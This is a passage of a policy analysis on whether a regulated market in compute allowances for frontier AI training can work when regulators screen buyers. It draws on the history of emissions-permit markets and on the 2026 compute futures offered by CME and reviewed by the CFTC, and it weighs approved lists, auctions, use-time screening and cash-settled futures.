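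Hahn and Hester mainly blame unclear property rights for the lack of trade between companies. States often had poor data on emissions, so a company couldn't be sure how many credits it had earned or whether regulators would accept a trade. Some states also confiscated part of the credits companies saved. A registry that recorded every compute allowance would avoid much of this confusion, so a compute market could require approval for each trade and still do better than the early credit programs.

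The Los Angeles area opened a market in nitrogen oxides and sulfur dioxide in 1994. Its rules barred sales from downwind to upwind sources, to keep pollution from collecting in the wrong places, and limited how long companies could save permits. Hahn and Stavins report that the average facility had only a 20% chance of trading, and cite an estimate by Gangadharan (2000) that transaction costs had reduced trading by 32%. That figure covers all transaction costs, including the difficulty of finding partners among very different businesses.

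Trading in Los Angeles grew as brokers arrived. They handled 28% of permit transactions in 1994 and 75% in 2001, by which time companies had transferred permits for more than 400,000 tons. Using regulators' random assignment of companies to two allocation schedules, Fowlie and Perloff (2008) found no sign that a company's first allocation affected how many permits it ended up with. The restriction based on wind direction did not prevent this trading. Every company knew in advance which sales the restriction ruled out, and nobody had to wait for an official to decide.

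The national sulfur dioxide market, which began in 1995, was open to any buyer. It too was thin at first, but the number of allowances traded roughly doubled each year for the first three years, and by 1996 brokers' average commission was below 2%. Hahn and Stavins report that the program saved between $250 million and $1.6 billion a year compared with conventional regulation.

Even this open market didn't find the cheapest outcome immediately. By one estimate, power companies spent $280 million more than necessary in 1995. Some met their own targets without trading, and in six of the 11 states with the most allowances, rules on what companies could charge customers gave them reasons to prefer other methods. Researchers disagree about how much the state rules mattered. Little trading in a compute market's first year or two might therefore reflect similar early problems, whether or not the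 market screened buyers.

Together the cases suggest that predictable restrictions harm trading less than case-by-case decisions do. But because none of these governments checked how dangerous a buyer was, the cases can't show how much trade a compute regulator's checks would prevent.

### Would the market be thin anyway?

Defenders of screening can reply that few companies are able to use enough compute to train the most advanced models, so the market would never be very liquid. Ball and Ramakrishnan's estimate of five to ten such firms in the United States supports them.

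The cost of each approval would hardly matter for a purchase as large as a frontier training run needs. But when there are few buyers, losing one does more damage. Suppose eight developers trade and only three may buy, which leaves 21 of the 56 possible seller-buyer pairings. If one of the three loses its approval, the remaining two can more easily keep the price low. If a second loses its approval, the last buyer can set the price. In an open market of 20 companies, losing two buyers would have little effect.

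Experience with concentrated markets is mixed. The four largest companies in the sulfur market received 43% of the allowances, and their decisions from 1995 to 1999 show no evidence of manipulation. The American market in CFCs, which damage the ozone layer, was more concentrated, with two producers, Du Pont and Allied Signal, making 75% of the country's supply. The EPA considered weakening their position by giving production permits to importers as well, but kept the market to producers because that was cheaper to run. The United States met its CFC targets, but nobody has established whether the two producers manipulated the permit price.

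A thin market can also discourage trading, which makes it thinner. A group of northeastern states started a market in nitrogen oxides allowances in 1999, and Farrell (2003) interviewed companies that took part. Some traded cautiously because they were unsure they could buy or sell allowances when they needed to. Others held back because they thought the market was so thin that their own trades would move the price against them. Screening could start the same cycle in a compute market that has just enough buyers.

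A small market can work when the companies in it know each other. Oil refineries traded actively in the 1980s market for lead in gasoline, partly because they already did business together. AI developers and cloud companies also negotiate large deals with each other, but the existing market for rented compute is not an encouraging model. *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), from the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, describes that market as fragmented. Buyers and sellers mostly set prices privately, and the agency warns that dominant participants may have significant power over those prices.

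Trading could also be slow if governments owned the allowances. Hahn and Stavins doubt that countries trading emissions rights under the Kyoto Protocol would act like firms trying to save money, since a government may care more about promoting its own industry. A state that saw compute as a source of military power might refuse to sell at almost any price, even to a buyer that had passed every check.

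### Approved lists and periodic auctions

A regulator can remove much of the cost and delay by approving buyers in advance. If a company pays 600 for annual approval and makes 12 purchases that year, approval costs 50 per purchase, and the smallest trade worth making falls from 200 units to 17. The company can also buy on the same day it finds a seller. A company that makes one purchase a year pays as much as it would for case-by-case approval.

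Government checks before a trade can even make trading cheaper. In the lead market, refineries sold credits before the EPA had verified them, and some turned out to be invalid, so buyers had to investigate sellers' reputations themselves. Kerr and Maré (1998), cited by Hahn and Stavins, estimated that such costs made the program 10 to 20% less cost-effective. A compute registry that confirmed both the allowances and the buyer's status would spare traders this work.

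An approved list makes each trade quicker and cheaper, but it doesn't add buyers. If only five of the 20 companies qualify, there are still only 95 possible pairings of buyer and seller.

Periodic auctions make it easier to trade when there are few approved buyers. If 20 approved companies each trade once a year on a day they choose, two will seldom want to trade on the same day. If the regulator holds an auction every three months, about five will come to each. They don't have to search for partners or bargain, and the regulator can finish its checks between auctions. In the sulfur market, the EPA's auctions may have kept transaction costs down by helping companies learn the going price.

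Transaction costs strengthen the case for selling allowances instead of giving them away, as Stavins argued in Resources. An auction gives them to the companies that value them most from the start, so fewer have to change hands later. For compute, bidders would have to pass the checks first, because the highest bidder may be the most dangerous one.

Approved companies would still need to trade between auctions, because a developer that runs out of allowances halfway through a training run may not be able to wait three months for the next auction. If there are only two approved bidders, they can also keep the price low in an auction, just as they can in other trades. The regulator could respond by setting a minimum price. If the two bidders value a unit at 8 and 6, a minimum of 7 raises the price from about 6 to 7, and the unit still goes to the developer that values it most. If the minimum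 were 9, neither would buy.

### Screening at the time of use

The regulator could instead let anyone buy and hold allowances but let only approved parties use them. All 380 pairings would then be possible again. Approval would have to be checked before a training run starts, because the end of the year, when the developer surrenders its allowances, would be too late. A cloud company could confirm that a customer was approved before running any large job, as it would in the Larkfield example.

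The main advantage is that dealers can take part. A dealer with no interest in training models could buy from a company that wants to sell today and sell to an approved developer two months later, so the company and the developer wouldn't have to wait for each other. European carbon trading shows how useful this is. Brokers arrived before the system started, and companies in different countries soon traded frequently at low cost.

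This method also works well with risk weights. A developer's weight applies only when it uses its allowances, so until then all allowances are identical and can trade at a single price. If the regulator had to price each transfer according to the buyer, two buyers on the same day could pay very different prices.

Setting the weights is still difficult. In 1995 Stavins ranked permit systems from simplest to most complex, starting with trading in inputs such as the lead in gasoline, then emissions, then risk itself. He noted that governments had tried the first two but not the third. Compute is an input, but weighting it by the holder's harm rate would move the system to the complex end of his ranking. The American CFC market weighted each gas by the damage it did to the ozone layer, which doesn't depend on who owns the permit.

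Screening at the time of use gives sellers fewer customers than the 380 pairings suggest. Every allowance has to end up with an approved user or go to waste, so a dealer will pay only what it expects one of the five approved users to pay later. If those five become two, prices fall for everyone. Dealers can hold out for a better price, though, which somewhat weakens the approved users' bargaining power.

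Approval risk would also affect the price. Suppose a developer is waiting for a decision and has a 60% chance of approval. A unit is worth 8 to it if it is approved, and it can resell the unit for 5 if it isn't. On average, the unit is worth

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.80.

If the regulator refuses several applicants at once, they may all try to sell, and the resale price could drop to 2. A developer that expected this would pay only 5.60. News about a single large approval could change the market price, so officials would need strict rules against leaking decisions or trading on them.

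Companies could also use their holdings to pressure the regulator. A developer that had already spent a billion dollars on allowances would have a strong reason to lobby for approval, and could tell politicians that a refusal would eliminate jobs. It would have less money at stake if it needed approval before buying.

Hoarding is probably the most serious weakness of this system. If the cap is 1,000 allowances and outsiders hold 300, developers can use only 700. A dealer that wants a profit will eventually sell, but a government that bought allowances to keep compute from a rival won't, and it wouldn't need anyone's permission to buy them. The regulator could limit how many allowances each unapproved holder may own, counting companies with the same owner together. A limit of 10 would be too low for a dealer to do much business, while a limit of 200 would let two hostile buyers keep 40% of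 the supply off the market. The regulator could also make allowances expire, but then dealers would be less willing to hold them.

### Trading the price of compute without acquiring any

A futures contract sets a price now for a later date. On 11 August, CME Group (2026) announced futures that would track the cost of renting Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips. Each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, about a month's use of one chip, and traders can fix prices up to 36 months ahead, according to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*.

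The contracts settle in cash. Suppose a developer buys one at $2.50 per GPU-hour, and the rental price index stands at $3 when the contract ends. The developer receives the 50-cent difference for each of the month's 730 hours, or $365. It still has to rent a chip, which costs $2,190 for the month at the new price. The $365 reduces its net cost to $1,825, the same as a month's rent at $2.50 per hour. If it never rents a chip, it still keeps the $365.

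In a contract with physical settlement, anyone who still holds a position when it expires has to deliver the commodity or accept delivery of it. The CFTC expects most compute contracts to settle in cash at first, because delivering computing power is difficult. But Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* reports that at least one planned exchange, from Architect Financial Markets, would let traders trade futures positions for actual computing capacity.

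A regulator of compute allowances could use the same distinction. It could let buyers that would fail its safety checks trade cash-settled futures on allowances, since these contracts can give them only money, and screen buyers only when a contract ended in the right to use compute. Open futures would be especially useful to developers that received few allowances. Hahn and Stavins explain that when future prices are uncertain and trading is restricted, companies with small allocations tend to spend too much on reducing their need for permits, and those with large allocations tend to spend too little. A developer that could fix its future costs would have less reason to overspend or underspend.

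Futures can't replace an active market in the allowances themselves, because they need a trustworthy price to settle against. Suppose a developer has bought futures on 10,000 allowances, and the contracts settle at the average price of that week's trades. If the only trade that week is its own purchase of 100 allowances, it can overpay by $1 per allowance, which costs it $100 but earns it $10,000 on the futures. This kind of manipulation becomes easier as the regulator approves fewer companies.

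The CFTC's similar worries about the market for rented chips have already delayed trading. It extended its review of CME's two contracts to 9 November, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*, 2026). On 23 October, more than two weeks after its planned launch date, CME was still waiting for approval (Basar, *CME on Track for Record Year*, 2026). CME's chief had complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product (Bautzer, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*, 2026).

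A compute regulator could make manipulation harder by settling futures against the price from its periodic auctions. A developer trying to move that price would have to outbid other approved companies for a large share of the allowances on sale, instead of arranging one small trade in a quiet week.
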